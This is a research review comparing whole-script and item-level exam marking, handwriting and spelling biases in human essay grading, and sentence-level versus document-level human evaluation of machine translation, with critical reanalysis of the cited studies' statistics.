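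Halo raises alpha because it makes a candidate's marks on different questions more alike, and a small halo could explain the gap between 0.752 and 0.795. If the exam had ten questions with equally variable marks, these alphas would correspond to average correlations between questions of 0.23 and 0.28. Adding a halo to the item-level marks would shift all ten of a candidate's marks by the same amount, up for some candidates and down for others, regardless of what they deserve. This would make the marks less accurate, but it would raise alpha to 0.795 if the halo's standard deviation were just a quarter of that of the marks on one question. If marks on a question had a standard deviation of two, the halo would typically be worth half a mark per answer.

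Alpha could also be lower because the examiners marked less carefully by item. They said that marking this way was boring and might lead to slips of attention, and random slips weaken the correlations between questions. In the ten-question example, slips would have to add a fifth to the variance of the marks on each question to explain the whole gap. Black and Curcin could have checked this by testing whether the 12 examiners disagreed more about the same answer when they marked by item. Ofqual reports strong agreement between examiners but gives no separate figures for the two methods.

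Ofqual's reading of alpha is also hard to reconcile with its report that halo appeared only in whole-script marking. Halo almost certainly raised the whole-script alpha, so at least part of the 0.043 is probably the bias itself. Kahneman's grades likewise became less consistent when he stopped grading booklet by booklet.

### What the rest of the script is evidence of

Some of the examiners defended the halo effect. They told Black and Curcin that a whole script lets them see how well the candidate understands the subject, trace an error from one answer to another, and balance a generous mark on one question with a harsher mark elsewhere.

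Tracing errors is the easiest of these to justify, because an earlier answer is relevant when the mark scheme allows follow-through marks. A general impression of the candidate's understanding is legitimate evidence mainly when an answer is ambiguous.

Balancing doubtful marks is harder to assess. Suppose two answers each deserve 4½ marks, but examiners can give only whole marks. One examiner who rounds the first up and the second down gets the correct total of 9. Two examiners who round at random will get 8 or 10 half the time. Balancing can therefore make the total more accurate, though it makes the marks for individual questions a little arbitrary. But it works only if the examiner offsets each mark rounded up with one rounded down, and an examiner who has come to like a candidate may not. Balancing also makes a candidate's marks less alike, which lowers alpha. Since alpha was higher for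 whole scripts, balancing probably wasn't the main way examiners used what they had seen.

Examiners can also react to qualities that only a whole script has. After marking, senior examiners read sample scripts to help decide how many marks each grade should require. Scharaschkin and Baird (2000), in *The effects of consistency of performance on A-level examiners' judgements of standards*, tested whether these judgements depend on how evenly a candidate performs across questions. A candidate can score 60 by getting six marks on each of ten questions, or by getting ten marks on five questions and two on the rest. Evenness affected the judgements after they allowed for the total mark and for differences between examiners. In biology, examiners judged uneven scripts less worthy of a grade than scripts that were very even or of average evenness. In sociology, they preferred very even scripts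 to those of average evenness.

The marking scheme gave no credit for evenness. An even performance arguably shows a grasp of the whole syllabus, but if it counts for that reason, the exam board should tell candidates. Examiners may also prefer even scripts because they are easier to judge. *The effect of scripts' profiles upon comparability judgements* cites several studies in which examiners found uneven scripts harder to compare, and adds that candidates with even profiles are uncommon. If examiners prefer even scripts for their ease of judging, evenness is similar to a surface cue, and an examiner who sees only a single answer cannot see it.

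Bramley (2012), in *The effect of manipulating features of examinees' scripts on their perceived quality*, similarly distinguishes valid from invalid influences on judgements of whole scripts, and gives handwriting as a presumably invalid example. Benton and Bramley (2015), in *The use of evidence in setting and maintaining standards*, are less worried about evenness. They point out that unevenness does not distort a comparison between two sets of scripts unless one set is more uneven than the other. That is reassuring for a board setting grade boundaries, but it wouldn't help a candidate with an uneven script whose grade depended on an examiner's overall impression.

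Baird and Scharaschkin later ran two experiments for *Is the whole worth more than the sum of the parts?* (2002), comparing judgements of single question papers with judgements of a candidate's work for an entire A level. When examiners saw all the work, they seemed to let strengths in one paper make up for weaknesses in another. When they judged papers separately, they made no such allowance and, according to the usual interpretation, which Benton and Bramley summarise, were more severe. Baird and Scharaschkin called this "tunnel vision" and expected more of it in the AS and A2 exams, which divided the A level into smaller parts.

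Fowles took this as a possible warning about item-level marking, but the two situations differ. Examiners who mark a single question award points for what is in the answer and don't have to decide whether it deserves an A. Adding up the marks then lets a strong answer compensate for a weak one, even if different examiners marked them. If examiners did become harsher, the board could lower the grade boundaries.

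### The search for a picture of the pupil

Sturman and Kispal looked for signs of a halo effect in 2003, when they compared paper and on-screen marking of English tests for pupils aged about 7 to 10. They noted that markers who read a whole paper could build up a "picture" of the pupil's attainment, and thought this most likely for questions about a story. Fowles reports that the story questions earned higher marks on screen than on paper in all three age groups, the opposite of what we would expect if the picture made markers more generous.

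This is evidence against the idea that knowing more about a pupil makes markers kinder, but not against halo, which should raise some pupils' marks and lower others'. If an examiner adds a mark to every answer by the stronger half of the class and takes one off every answer by the weaker half, the average stays the same. The effect would show up in how closely each pupil's marks resemble one another. Raikes, Greatorex and Shaw (2004), in *From Paper to Screen*, add that Sturman and Kispal called for more research at the level of individual pupils. Sturman and Kispal's comparison changed both the medium and the amount that markers saw, a problem that Fowles's experiment would avoid.

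### Keeping related questions together

Exam boards can preserve some of the useful evidence by keeping related questions together for one marker. Pinot de Moira argues that this keeps valid halo effects while removing the harmful ones. Someone still has to decide which questions belong together. Raikes and colleagues consulted senior examiners in maths, physics, chemistry and general studies, who generally felt that boards should never split up the parts of a single question. Some science papers also had a mark for written communication that covered several questions, so one person needed to read the answers to all of those questions.

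Grouping questions doesn't separate good halo from bad as neatly as Pinot de Moira suggests. An examiner who needs part (a) in order to mark part (b) fairly will also form an impression from part (a). Grouping also means that examiners' errors cancel out less, though the loss is small if the groups are small. In the earlier ten-question example, the standard deviation of the total error fell to 3.2 marks with ten examiners. It would fall to 3.6 with five examiners marking two questions each, and to 4.7 with two examiners marking five each.

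Exam boards can't plan for every connection between parts of a script. Candidates sometimes cross out an answer and rewrite it elsewhere. In a 2001 trial of on-screen marking in England, many pupils wrote outside the area markers could see. The senior examiners told Raikes and colleagues that they may be more inclined to give a candidate the benefit of the doubt when an answer looks incomplete. If so, missing evidence would make marking more lenient, which is the opposite of tunnel vision's effect.

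Black and Curcin suggested a flexible approach to help examiners stay focused. Some examiners already mark by item until they have learned the mark scheme, then switch to whole scripts. This may relieve boredom, but it also allows the halo effect to return for the rest of the marking.

Splitting a script also makes some handwriting harder to read. The senior examiners said that when they can't make out a number or symbol, it helps to look for other examples in the script. An examiner who sees only one answer may have nothing to compare it with. Some of the senior examiners also found it a problem to keep adjusting to new handwriting, especially when the answers were short. Bad handwriting could therefore do more harm in item-level marking, where examiners would have less chance to get used to each candidate's writing, even if a single messy answer is less tiring than a whole messy script.

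## Handwriting, spelling and length in human essay marking

For about a century, researchers have tested whether handwriting affects marks by giving markers the same essay in good and bad handwriting. In 1927, James asked teachers to grade four average compositions, two in good handwriting and two in bad, and to grade them again two months later with some of the handwriting swapped. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) reports that legible handwriting was worth nine points.

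In 1976 Markham had 45 teachers and 36 student teachers rate paragraphs that varied in content and handwriting. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) reports that papers in better handwriting consistently scored higher, whatever their content. The teachers' age, experience and qualifications made no significant difference to the scores they gave.

Graham and colleagues combined the results of 17 papers that used this kind of design. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. A negative number means the version described received lower marks.

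| Version of the text | Comparisons | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting, all writers | 9 | −0.76 |
| Poor handwriting, school pupils | 5 | −1.03 |
| Poor handwriting, college students | 4 | −0.39 |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 |

The poor handwriting was readable, and the misspelled versions had errors in roughly 3% to 13% of their words, so these were not extreme cases. Klein and Taub (2005), in *The effect of variations in handwriting and print*, found that the biases from different cues added up. They had 53 teachers grade compositions that experts had awarded 80%, varying the legibility, the writing tool and decoration such as underlining. Pupils with bad handwriting often spell badly too, so they may lose marks for both.

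Graham and colleagues estimate that poor handwriting would move a typical school essay from the 50th percentile to somewhere between the 22nd and the 10th. This probably exaggerates the drop. In most of the handwriting experiments, many people marked the same one or two essays, so the standard deviation mainly measures disagreement between markers rather than differences between candidates. Suppose candidates' marks have a standard deviation of 15, but different markers' marks for the same essay have a standard deviation of only 6. An effect of −1.03 is then about six marks, which would move a typical candidate to the 34th percentile. The experiments on typing used dozens of essays each, so their standard deviations include differences between essays. Typing could therefore lower marks more than bad handwriting does, despite the smaller number in the table.

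The figure for school pupils also depends heavily on old evidence. Two studies from 1929 supplied 450 of its 605 markers and found effects of −1.10 and −1.30. The only handwriting study that Graham and colleagues classed as a true experiment, by Marshall and Powers in 1969, found an effect of −0.38. Eight of the nine comparisons favoured good handwriting, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

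### Trained examiners

The markers in these handwriting experiments had no training in scoring the essays, and many were student teachers. Exam boards, by contrast, use mark schemes and standardise their examiners. Meadows and Billington conclude that, on balance, handwriting does not bias experienced examiners.

Some of their evidence is weaker than this suggests. They cite Baird, who found no handwriting bias in A-level chemistry and English literature, but by their description Baird compared "male" and "female" handwriting. An examiner could treat those alike and still penalise messy writing. A 2001 study by Craig is more relevant. It found that messy handwriting had no effect on the ratings of essays by learners of English, though only four expert raters took part. Massey (1983) also found that untidiness was unrelated to examiners' marks in A-level English literature.

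Examiners notice handwriting. No More Marking's *Can AI solve handwriting bias?* quotes GCSE English examiners from a 2018 Ofqual study. One said that two and a half sides of readable writing in paragraphs looked like a typical 5 out of 8, even "if you read none of these words". Another inferred from scruffy writing that the candidate couldn't be bothered to write much. These remarks don't show that the marks changed, but a teacher who had compared two essays for the company later admitted that bad handwriting had swayed the decision. No More Marking, which runs assessments based on such comparisons, argues that biases cancel out when many judgements of each essay are collected. Collecting many judgements, like item-level marking, removes differences between markers but not a reaction they share.

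For Pearson's *Digital Assessment Research* (2024), ten experienced markers scored 72 International GCSE English scripts in handwritten and typed form, at least a week apart. Half the markers started with the handwritten versions and half with the typed ones. The format had no significant effect, although handwritten answers sometimes scored slightly higher on the question worth the most marks. This is encouraging compared with the −0.48 in the table, but it is weak evidence about the effect of neatness. If neat writing gained a mark over type and messy writing lost one, the average difference would be zero.

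Training on a particular cue may also help. Russell and Tao (2004) showed markers the research on bias against typed essays, had them practise on examples and told them to keep a mental count of the errors they saw. The bias fell from −0.47 to −0.03, although the markers still graded whole essays. Graham and colleagues note that ordinary rubric training had not removed the bias.

### When spelling and length should count

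In four of the five spelling experiments that Graham and colleagues combined, markers were supposed to judge content, so spelling should not have counted. Three of these found effects between −0.32 and −0.59, and the fourth found almost none (0.03), even though it had the highest known rate of misspelling. In the fifth, markers judged writing quality, which may reasonably include spelling. Markers also judged writing quality in two of the five grammar experiments, so part of the −0.56 effect for grammar could be fair marking.

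Even someone who marks only content may have to withhold a mark if the spelling makes a sentence impossible to understand. But poor spelling doesn't justify a lower content mark when the meaning is clear.

Length is harder to test because adding words usually adds content. Massey found that longer answers and answers with more quotations got higher marks, but in a literature exam those answers may have deserved them. Typing avoids this problem because it changes how long an answer looks without changing its words. Some of Pearson's markers said typed answers seemed shorter, which could explain the slightly lower marks on the longest question. Pearson plans to encourage markers to focus on the quality of the content and not on how long an answer looks.

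### What splitting hides

Item-level marking can hide details that can affect marks, such as a candidate's name, school and earlier answers. *Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) combined 20 experiments in which graders learned something irrelevant about a student, such as their ethnicity, appearance or poor earlier work. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations. But a board can also hide names on whole scripts, so some of this protection comes from anonymity rather than from splitting the scripts.

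When a script is split into separate answers, each answer still shows the candidate's handwriting, spelling and phrasing, as well as its own length, but not the length of the whole script. Handwriting can also partly undo anonymity. In Baird's experiments, examiners identified candidates' gender from handwriting 75% of the time, when guessing would have been right about half the time. Neither the names nor the gender style of the handwriting had a consistent effect on marks, so anonymity may remove little bias where mark schemes are tight.

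What markers know about a candidate can also change how they react to handwriting. Bull and Stevens (1979) attached photographs of supposed authors to an essay, and handwriting affected the ratings only when the author was female. Chase (1979) found that the effect of handwriting depended on what markers knew about the writer's previous achievement. An examiner who has read a candidate's first six answers has similar knowledge, so hiding those answers could plausibly change the handwriting effect. But neither experiment split a script, and a photograph is very different from six answers.

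Pinot de Moira suggests that one messy answer is less tiring to mark than a whole messy script, but gives no data, and no published study appears to have tested the idea. An exam board could look for the effect in whole-script marking by checking whether the penalty for bad handwriting grows from the first answer to the last. Even if it does, splitting scripts would spread the messy answers among other candidates' work without reducing the amount of bad handwriting an examiner reads in a day, so some of the tiredness might lower the next candidate's marks instead.

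### When one feature affects the ratings of others

In their Swiss study, Trüb and colleagues found that spelling and at least one other feature influenced ratings of other aspects of the texts. They had the texts typed, which ruled out the influence of handwriting, but left the errors in.

| Feature of the text, as rated by experts | Other ratings it influenced |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | All except communicative effect |
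| Spelling | All except coherence |
| Punctuation | Coherence, spelling, complexity and correctness of grammar |
| Complexity of grammar | Vocabulary |
| Cohesion (linking of sentences) | Correctness of grammar |
| Coherence | Communicative effect |
| Communicative effect, level of detail, correctness of grammar | None |

Vocabulary and spelling had the largest effects. The trainee teachers' ratings of correct grammar, like their ratings of communicative effect, barely reflected the feature they were supposed to measure. With the other features held constant, a text whose spelling was one standard deviation better was rated 0.27 standard deviations higher for correct grammar. A text whose grammar was one standard deviation better was rated 0.10 higher, which was not statistically significant.

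The halo effect may not explain all of this. The experts' ratings contained some error, and good spellers tend to write better grammar, so the experts' spelling ratings could partly reflect differences in grammar that their grammar ratings missed. Most of the trainees (77%) had never assessed English texts before. They also had to rate each text as a whole before rating the nine criteria, which may have encouraged them to fit the separate ratings to their first impression.

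Experiments that alter a single feature avoid the problem with the experts' ratings. Trüb and colleagues describe one by Jansen and others (2021), who improved or worsened the spelling in secondary-school essays. This changed the ratings for five other criteria, including vocabulary and the support of arguments, but not the rating for the introduction and conclusion. In another, by Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), raters gave good content marks to a well-spelled, grammatical text that did not cover the required content, and low content marks to an error-filled text that did. The raters made these mistakes even when they used a rubric, so listing the criteria separately is not enough to prevent them.

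Having a different person score each trait might work better. When Lai and colleagues tried this, scores on different traits correlated less strongly than when one person scored them all. The most relevant pair is development of ideas and conventions (spelling, punctuation, capitals and grammar), where the correlation was .42 instead of .55. For every trait, the people who scored only that trait also agreed with one another slightly more than the people who scored everything.

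But much of the overlap between trait scores remained when raters scored only one trait per essay. Using only these scores and correcting for raters' inconsistency, Lai and colleagues estimated the correlation between development and conventions at .62. In another of their models, the component that the single-trait scores shared was about twice as large as the component specific to any one trait. Pupils who spell well may also develop their ideas better, or the raters who scored only development may have been reacting to the spelling. Lai and colleagues did not alter the spelling, so their data can't separate these explanations.

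Lai and colleagues also found that organisation contributed most to the halo and conventions least. This only appears to conflict with the Swiss results, because Lai and colleagues measured how closely each score followed the shared component, while Trüb and colleagues measured which features of a text changed the other scores. Bad spelling can lower the other marks even if the spelling mark itself is accurate.

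### Changing the ticks to fit the total

Halo can also work backwards, when a marker decides what an answer deserves and then adjusts the parts to produce that total. Moons and Vandervieren, in *Blind versus visible checkbox grading*, looked for this in a Flemish maths exam. Ten assessors marked the same 30 handwritten exams by ticking statements such as "curly bracket is missing", and a computer turned the ticks into marks. Each assessor could see the points for each statement and the resulting total on half of the questions, but only the statements on the rest.

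If assessors adjust their ticks to reach a total they like, hiding the points should make them agree more. Over the whole exam, agreement was 0.722 with the points hidden and 0.698 with them visible, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The difference was not significant. Agreement was significantly higher on three questions with the points hidden and on one with them visible. But Moons and Vandervieren ran ten such tests, and after dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by ten to allow for this, only the question where agreement was higher with the points visible still shows a significant difference.

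The ticks are better evidence of adjustment. On one question, a missing bracket lost a third of the marks, and assessors who could see this deduction ticked "curly bracket is missing" much less often than assessors who couldn't, for the same answers. On another question, assessors who could see the deductions were more willing to accept an explanation that lacked some of the required keywords. They seem to have considered the marks when deciding which boxes to tick.

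This may have made the marks less consistent but no less fair. Losing a third of the marks for a bracket error is harsh, and an assessor who overlooks the error may be making up for a bad mark scheme. On the question where visible points helped, Moons and Vandervieren suspect that assessors used the points to check a complicated scheme, by comparing the marks they had given similar answers.

The assessors could see both the points for each statement and the total, so either could have influenced them. They also saw the whole handwritten answer in both conditions. Hiding the points may stop an assessor from adjusting the ticks to reach a particular mark, but untidy work can still make a doubtful step look wrong.

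### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied handwriting or spelling and also varied whether examiners marked whole scripts or single answers. A small addition to Black and Curcin's design would make it such an experiment. For every script, six of the 12 examiners would get a neat copy and the other six a messy one, and each examiner would mark that copy both as a whole and one answer at a time.

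Twelve examiners might be too few, because a change in an effect is harder to detect than the effect itself. Suppose messy writing lowers marks by 0.4 standard deviations when examiners mark whole scripts and by 0.6 when they mark single answers. If each examiner marked only one copy under one method, the experiment would need about 3,100 examiners for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having each examiner mark many scripts under both methods would reduce this number considerably.

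Lai and colleagues' design could provide a similar test for spelling. The researchers would correct the spelling in half of the essays and change nothing else. If the raters who scored only development gave the corrected essays higher marks, spelling would still be affecting the mark for ideas despite the division of criteria. Comparing the size of this effect with the effect among raters who scored all four traits would show whether the division had weakened or strengthened the influence of spelling.

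## Translations judged sentence by sentence and as whole documents

Professional translators have judged the output of the same machine translation systems both as isolated sentences and as whole documents. Research on essay marking lacks such a direct comparison. The translations are typed, so the surface cue that might sway the judges is fluency rather than handwriting.

People who rate translations usually judge adequacy, which is how much of the original's meaning the translation keeps, and fluency, which is how well it reads in the new language. Castilho (2020), in *On the Same Page?*, had translators rate each on a four-point scale, from "none of it" to "all of it" for adequacy and from "no fluency" to "native" for fluency. Other researchers ask for a score out of 100, or for a choice between two translations. Researchers have traditionally shown raters one sentence at a time in random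 order, partly because an eight-sentence article then yields eight judgements instead of one.

Fluency is part of a translation's quality, but it becomes a surface cue when it affects the mark for adequacy. For example, "The meeting is on Tuesday" is fluent but inaccurate if the day in the original is Thursday.

### Parity in sentences but not in documents

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored isolated sentences, and the average scores for the human and machine translations did not differ significantly.

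Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the same translations differently. They hired professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience and showed them a human and a machine translation together. The translators chose the better one or called a tie. Those judging adequacy also saw the Chinese original, while those judging fluency saw only the English. Everyone judged both isolated sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

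| Question | Text shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy | Document | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Document | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The raters significantly preferred the human translation on fluency whether they judged single sentences or whole documents. They significantly preferred it on adequacy only when they saw whole documents, choosing it in 104 of 178 untied judgements, compared with 86 of 189 for sentences. Since professionals also found no significant difference in adequacy when judging isolated sentences, the crowd workers' lack of expertise can't fully explain Hassan's result.

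The experiment was small. Läubli and colleagues discarded the sentence judgements of raters who had also seen the full articles those sentences came from, which left two people per question. That is too few to show that context matters more for adequacy than for fluency. Leaving out ties, the human translation's share rose by 13 percentage points on adequacy and by 8 on fluency, and chance could easily produce that 5-point gap.

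A document also gives a rater more evidence than a sentence does, even if no error spans two sentences. Suppose the human translation is slightly better in every sentence, so that a rater who sees one sentence picks it 52.5% of the time. A rater who weighs eight such sentences together would pick it about 57% of the time, because chance differences between sentences partly cancel out. Raters actually chose the human translation 58% of the time for documents and 46% of the time for sentences, though the margin of error for sentences just reaches 52.5%. The extra evidence could therefore explain most of the shift, but only if chance made the sentence result unusually low.

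### A festival with two names

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an error that can be missed when sentences are judged in isolation. In the machine translation of a news article, a Hong Kong festival is the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. The human translator wrote "2016 Ullam Cultural Festival" both times. Readers can tell that something is wrong when they see both machine-translated sentences, but they have no particular reason to doubt the name if they read only the second, without the Chinese.

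A rater who could see the Chinese source might still object to "Python", so the example combines an inconsistency with an ordinary mistranslation. If the machine had used "Hungry Ghost Festival", another English name for the event, each sentence would be correct on its own, and only someone who read both could notice the switch. In a similar case from the 2018 experiment, the machine translated one app's name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in a single article.

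But such inconsistencies probably don't explain the whole result. For the 2020 paper, a bilingual co-author checked 150 sentences for errors with the rest of each document in view. The machine made at least one error in 118 of them and the human translator in 81. Errors that the co-author classed mainly as problems of wider context, such as a wrong pronoun, appeared in only 12 of the machine's sentences and 6 of the human's. Some mistranslated names also belong in this group, but many of the machine's extra errors were wrong words or words in the wrong order. Raters who saw isolated sentences could see those errors and still did not prefer the human translation.

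Context may have helped evaluators more by showing what a sentence meant than by exposing contradictions. Castilho and two other researchers surveyed 300 sentences and found that more than a third could not be translated properly without further context. One sentence in Castilho's 2020 experiment began "It would see employees enjoy a three-day weekend", where "it" referred to a plan for a four-day week mentioned two sentences earlier. Of two translators who saw the sentence alone, one gave the translation full marks, and the other said it kept little of the meaning because there was no way to tell how to translate "it".

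### Documents stitched together from different translators

After these findings, the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) began showing raters the surrounding document while they scored each segment (a sentence or short paragraph). In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the resulting scores reflect anything about the document.

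Nine machine systems and a human translated 23 English documents from news, social media and fiction into Korean. Ten professional translators scored the translated segments under three conditions. In the first, they saw each segment alone; in the second, in a coherent document, translated throughout by the same system; and in the third, in a mixed document, whose segments came from different systems but stayed in their original order. Two raters scored each of the 3,070 segments in each condition, for 18,420 ratings in all.

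Mixing makes a Korean text noticeably odd because the verb at the end of a Korean sentence shows how formal and polite the speaker is being. One mixed document moved from plain to formal polite to informal polite within three sentences. The raters did not know that some documents were mixed, but they had instructions to highlight such inconsistencies and lower the segment's score, as for any other error.

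| Measure | Isolated segments | Coherent documents | Mixed documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 85.56 | 86.11 | 86.93 |
| Errors marked per segment | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Segments with no errors marked | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Seconds spent per segment | 76 | 61 | 56 |

The mixed documents scored slightly higher than the coherent ones, when they should have scored lowest. The difference was well within the three points that Kim and colleagues had chosen to treat as negligible. Raters did not mark more errors in the mixed documents, or place more of their marks near the joins between segments. None of 14 automatic metrics penalised the mixed documents by more than a negligible amount.

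Readers can notice mixing, even though the raters didn't penalise it. In a separate check, three researchers read 102 pairs of passages, each pair containing a coherent and a mixed version of the same six segments, and chose the one that read like the work of a single translator. They picked the coherent version 87.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore attribute the raters' failure to the evaluation procedure, which gives people no place to record incoherence, rather than to an inability to perceive it.

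That conclusion goes a little too far. The raters could have recorded incoherence, since their instructions told them to mark it and deduct points. The three researchers were different people, who saw both versions side by side and had been asked about consistency. The ten translators may not have noticed the changes while concentrating on one segment after another. Either way, the scores did not reflect whether the document was coherent.

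Kim and colleagues also argue that coherent documents changed how raters judged. Scores for isolated segments predicted 52% of the variation in scores for mixed documents but only 20% for coherent ones. They infer that raters used the context when it made sense and otherwise judged each segment separately. Another possible explanation is the same cancelling of errors that helps exam boards. When a document is coherent, the same two people score all of one system's segments, whereas in the other two conditions those segments probably went to more raters. Averaging over more raters reduces noise, so the isolated and mixed scores would predict each other better regardless of how raters used the context.

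Whole documents mattered in 2018 but not in 2026, possibly because the experiments used different languages, tested different things and asked raters for different judgements. In 2018, raters gave one verdict on a whole article, whereas in 2026 they scored each segment. WMT's 2019 campaign included both kinds of judgement. In the results that Läubli and colleagues cite, a human translation into Czech beat a leading machine system by 11–22% in standardised scores when raters judged segments alone, by 24% when they judged segments in context, and by 39% when they judged whole documents. Asking for a verdict on the document seems to have made more difference than displaying it, although accumulated evidence could again be part of the reason.

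### Agreement that depends on what is counted

Kim and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much raters agreed. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it is a different statistic from the Cronbach's alpha used for exam scripts. They calculated it first from two raters' scores for each segment, then from each rater's average score for each document.

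| Unit compared | Isolated segments | Coherent documents | Mixed documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | 0.172 | 0.155 | 0.225 |
| Document | 0.149 | 0.186 | 0.128 |

Raters of coherent documents agreed least about segments and most about documents. This can happen when their differences on segments cancel out across a document. Suppose one rater gives the two segments of a good document 90 and 70, and the two segments of a weaker document 70 and 50. Another rater gives 70 and 90, then 50 and 70. They differ by 20 points on every segment, so alpha per segment is only 0.125. But both average 80 for the first document and 60 for the second, so alpha per document is 1.

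Kim and colleagues think something similar happened in their experiment: raters used the context in their own ways when they scored segments but arrived at similar overall impressions. The per-document figures are weak evidence for this. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.128 for mixed documents is largely an artefact, because two raters' averages for the same system could cover different segments. The same problem probably affects the 0.149 for isolated segments, which the raters received at random. Coherent documents may have the highest figure only because they were the one condition in which both raters averaged the same segments.

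The figures per segment make a fairer comparison, and they again show that agreement is a poor guide to validity. Agreement was highest for the documents that Kim and colleagues had deliberately made incoherent by combining the work of ten translators in each one. Choosing a procedure by its reliability per segment would therefore favour incoherent documents. Raters who ignore the context may agree more because they have fewer things to disagree about. Even the highest figure is far below 0.667, a conventional minimum for acceptable reliability.

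In one of Castilho's examples, three translators judged the translation of an isolated sentence about football, in which the machine had mistranslated "fired" and "box". Two of them missed the error and agreed that the translation kept all of the original's meaning. They apparently didn't realise that the sentence was about football, and one couldn't tell whether "Hazard" was a person. The third, who recognised the football terms, said that the translation kept none of the meaning.

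Low agreement isn't a sign of validity either. When Castilho asked translators for a single score for each document, they agreed less on adequacy than when they scored isolated sentences. One pair gave the same score to 63% of isolated sentences but only 44% of documents, and agreement in a group of three fell from 67% to 42%. Castilho suggests that a document usually contains both good and poor sentences, and that translators differ in how they combine them into one score.

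In a follow-up study, *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project* (Castilho, 2021), eight translators saw the full text but scored each sentence separately. Agreement on adequacy was nearly as high as for isolated sentences, at 0.294 against 0.320 in one set of texts and 0.223 against 0.236 in another. Most of the earlier loss in agreement seems to have come from giving a whole document a single score, not from seeing the context.

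### Screens, tiredness and errors lost in long texts

The way a document is displayed affects how raters use it. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compared two WMT campaigns. In 2019, raters saw a document's segments one at a time, in order, and could not go back. In 2020, they saw the entire document on one screen. The average time for 200 segments rose 68%, from 1 hour 6 minutes to 1 hour 51 minutes. Raters slowed down most at the start of each document, which suggests that they were reading ahead. But they went back and changed only 1.9% of their segment scores.

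This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that raters worked faster when they could see a document. The results may differ because the two teams used different comparison conditions. Kim's isolated segments came in random order, so raters had to work out each one from scratch, whereas the 2019 raters had at least read everything up to that point.

The full screen had mixed effects on reliability. When scores within 15 points of each other counted as equal, agreement on whole documents rose from 0.28 to 0.33, while agreement on averaged segment scores fell from 0.43 to 0.39. Measured by Krippendorff's alpha, agreement fell for both in the four languages the campaigns shared. The campaigns also used different texts and systems, and Grundkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled comparison could establish the screen's effect.

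Evaluators may miss small errors when they judge whole documents. The translators in Castilho's first experiment were a little less confident that they had recognised every problem in full texts (4.8 on a six-point scale, against 5.2 for sentences), and found full texts much more tiring to assess. Grundkiewicz and colleagues suspect that a long "wall of text" leads raters to give safe, middling scores. In Kim's experiment, raters marked about 13% fewer major errors per segment in coherent documents than in isolated segments. Some of that drop may be an improvement, because a phrase that looks wrong on its own can be acceptable in context.

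The objection applies more to giving a long text a single score than to showing evaluators the context. When Castilho's translators scored each sentence with the full text in view, they found the work less tiring, and errors easier to spot than in isolated sentences. This is similar to grouping related exam questions, since the evaluator keeps the relevant evidence but still judges something small and definite.

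### Did raters lean on fluency?

The detailed 2018 results suggest that raters did not rely on fluency when judging the adequacy of isolated sentences. Someone who can't tell whether a sentence is accurate might judge it by how it sounds. That could have explained why the machine did better when raters saw less, since neural machine translation had a reputation for fluent output. But raters found the human translation more fluent even in isolated sentences. If the adequacy raters had relied on fluency, they should have favoured the human translation too, yet they chose the machine slightly more often.

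This argument has a gap because different people judged fluency and adequacy. Most of the adequacy raters were native Chinese speakers, and Läubli and colleagues suggest that they may have been more tolerant of the machine's literal English than native English speakers would be.

The 2020 paper comes closer to a direct test. The researchers ordered another human translation of the same articles, which the agency edited heavily for fluency. The editing seems to have removed some content, since 62 of 150 sentences lacked words important to the meaning, compared with 22 in the original human translation. Raters who saw isolated sentences preferred the original translation on adequacy by 56.7% to 32.7%, so fluency did not hide the missing content from them.

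In isolated sentences, raters preferred the edited translation to the machine's on adequacy, by 46.6% to 34.6%, but preferred the machine's to the more accurate original, by 49.5% to 41.4%. Raters also preferred the original to the edited version, which makes the preferences circular. In whole documents, raters preferred the original to both of the others. Polish may have impressed isolated-sentence raters when the alternative was a machine's prose. But each comparison had only two to four raters, and the machine's lead over the original was not statistically significant, so chance or differences between raters could also have produced the circular preferences.

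Judging sentences in isolation seems to create conditions in which evaluators could rely more on fluency. In Castilho's follow-up, translators used a six-point scale to rate how easily they could recognise problems. Seeing the full text raised the rating for adequacy from 4.12 to 5.25, but for fluency only from 4.62 to 4.87. Removing the full text therefore takes away more evidence about meaning than about style. In the toy calculation of an evaluator's weights, this kind of loss increases the weight on the remaining cues. But these ratings describe how easy the translators found the task, and don't show what determined their scores.

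Kim's experiment gives little sign that raters rely much more on fluency when they see isolated segments. If they did, smooth but inaccurate systems should have ranked higher with isolated segments than with coherent documents, but the two rankings were nearly the same (Kendall's tau = 0.895). This comparison would miss the effect if the most fluent systems were also the most accurate, and the raters gave a single score that covered both qualities. None of these experiments varied a translation's fluency while keeping its meaning the same, so they give clearer evidence that raters miss errors in isolated segments than of what those raters rely on instead.

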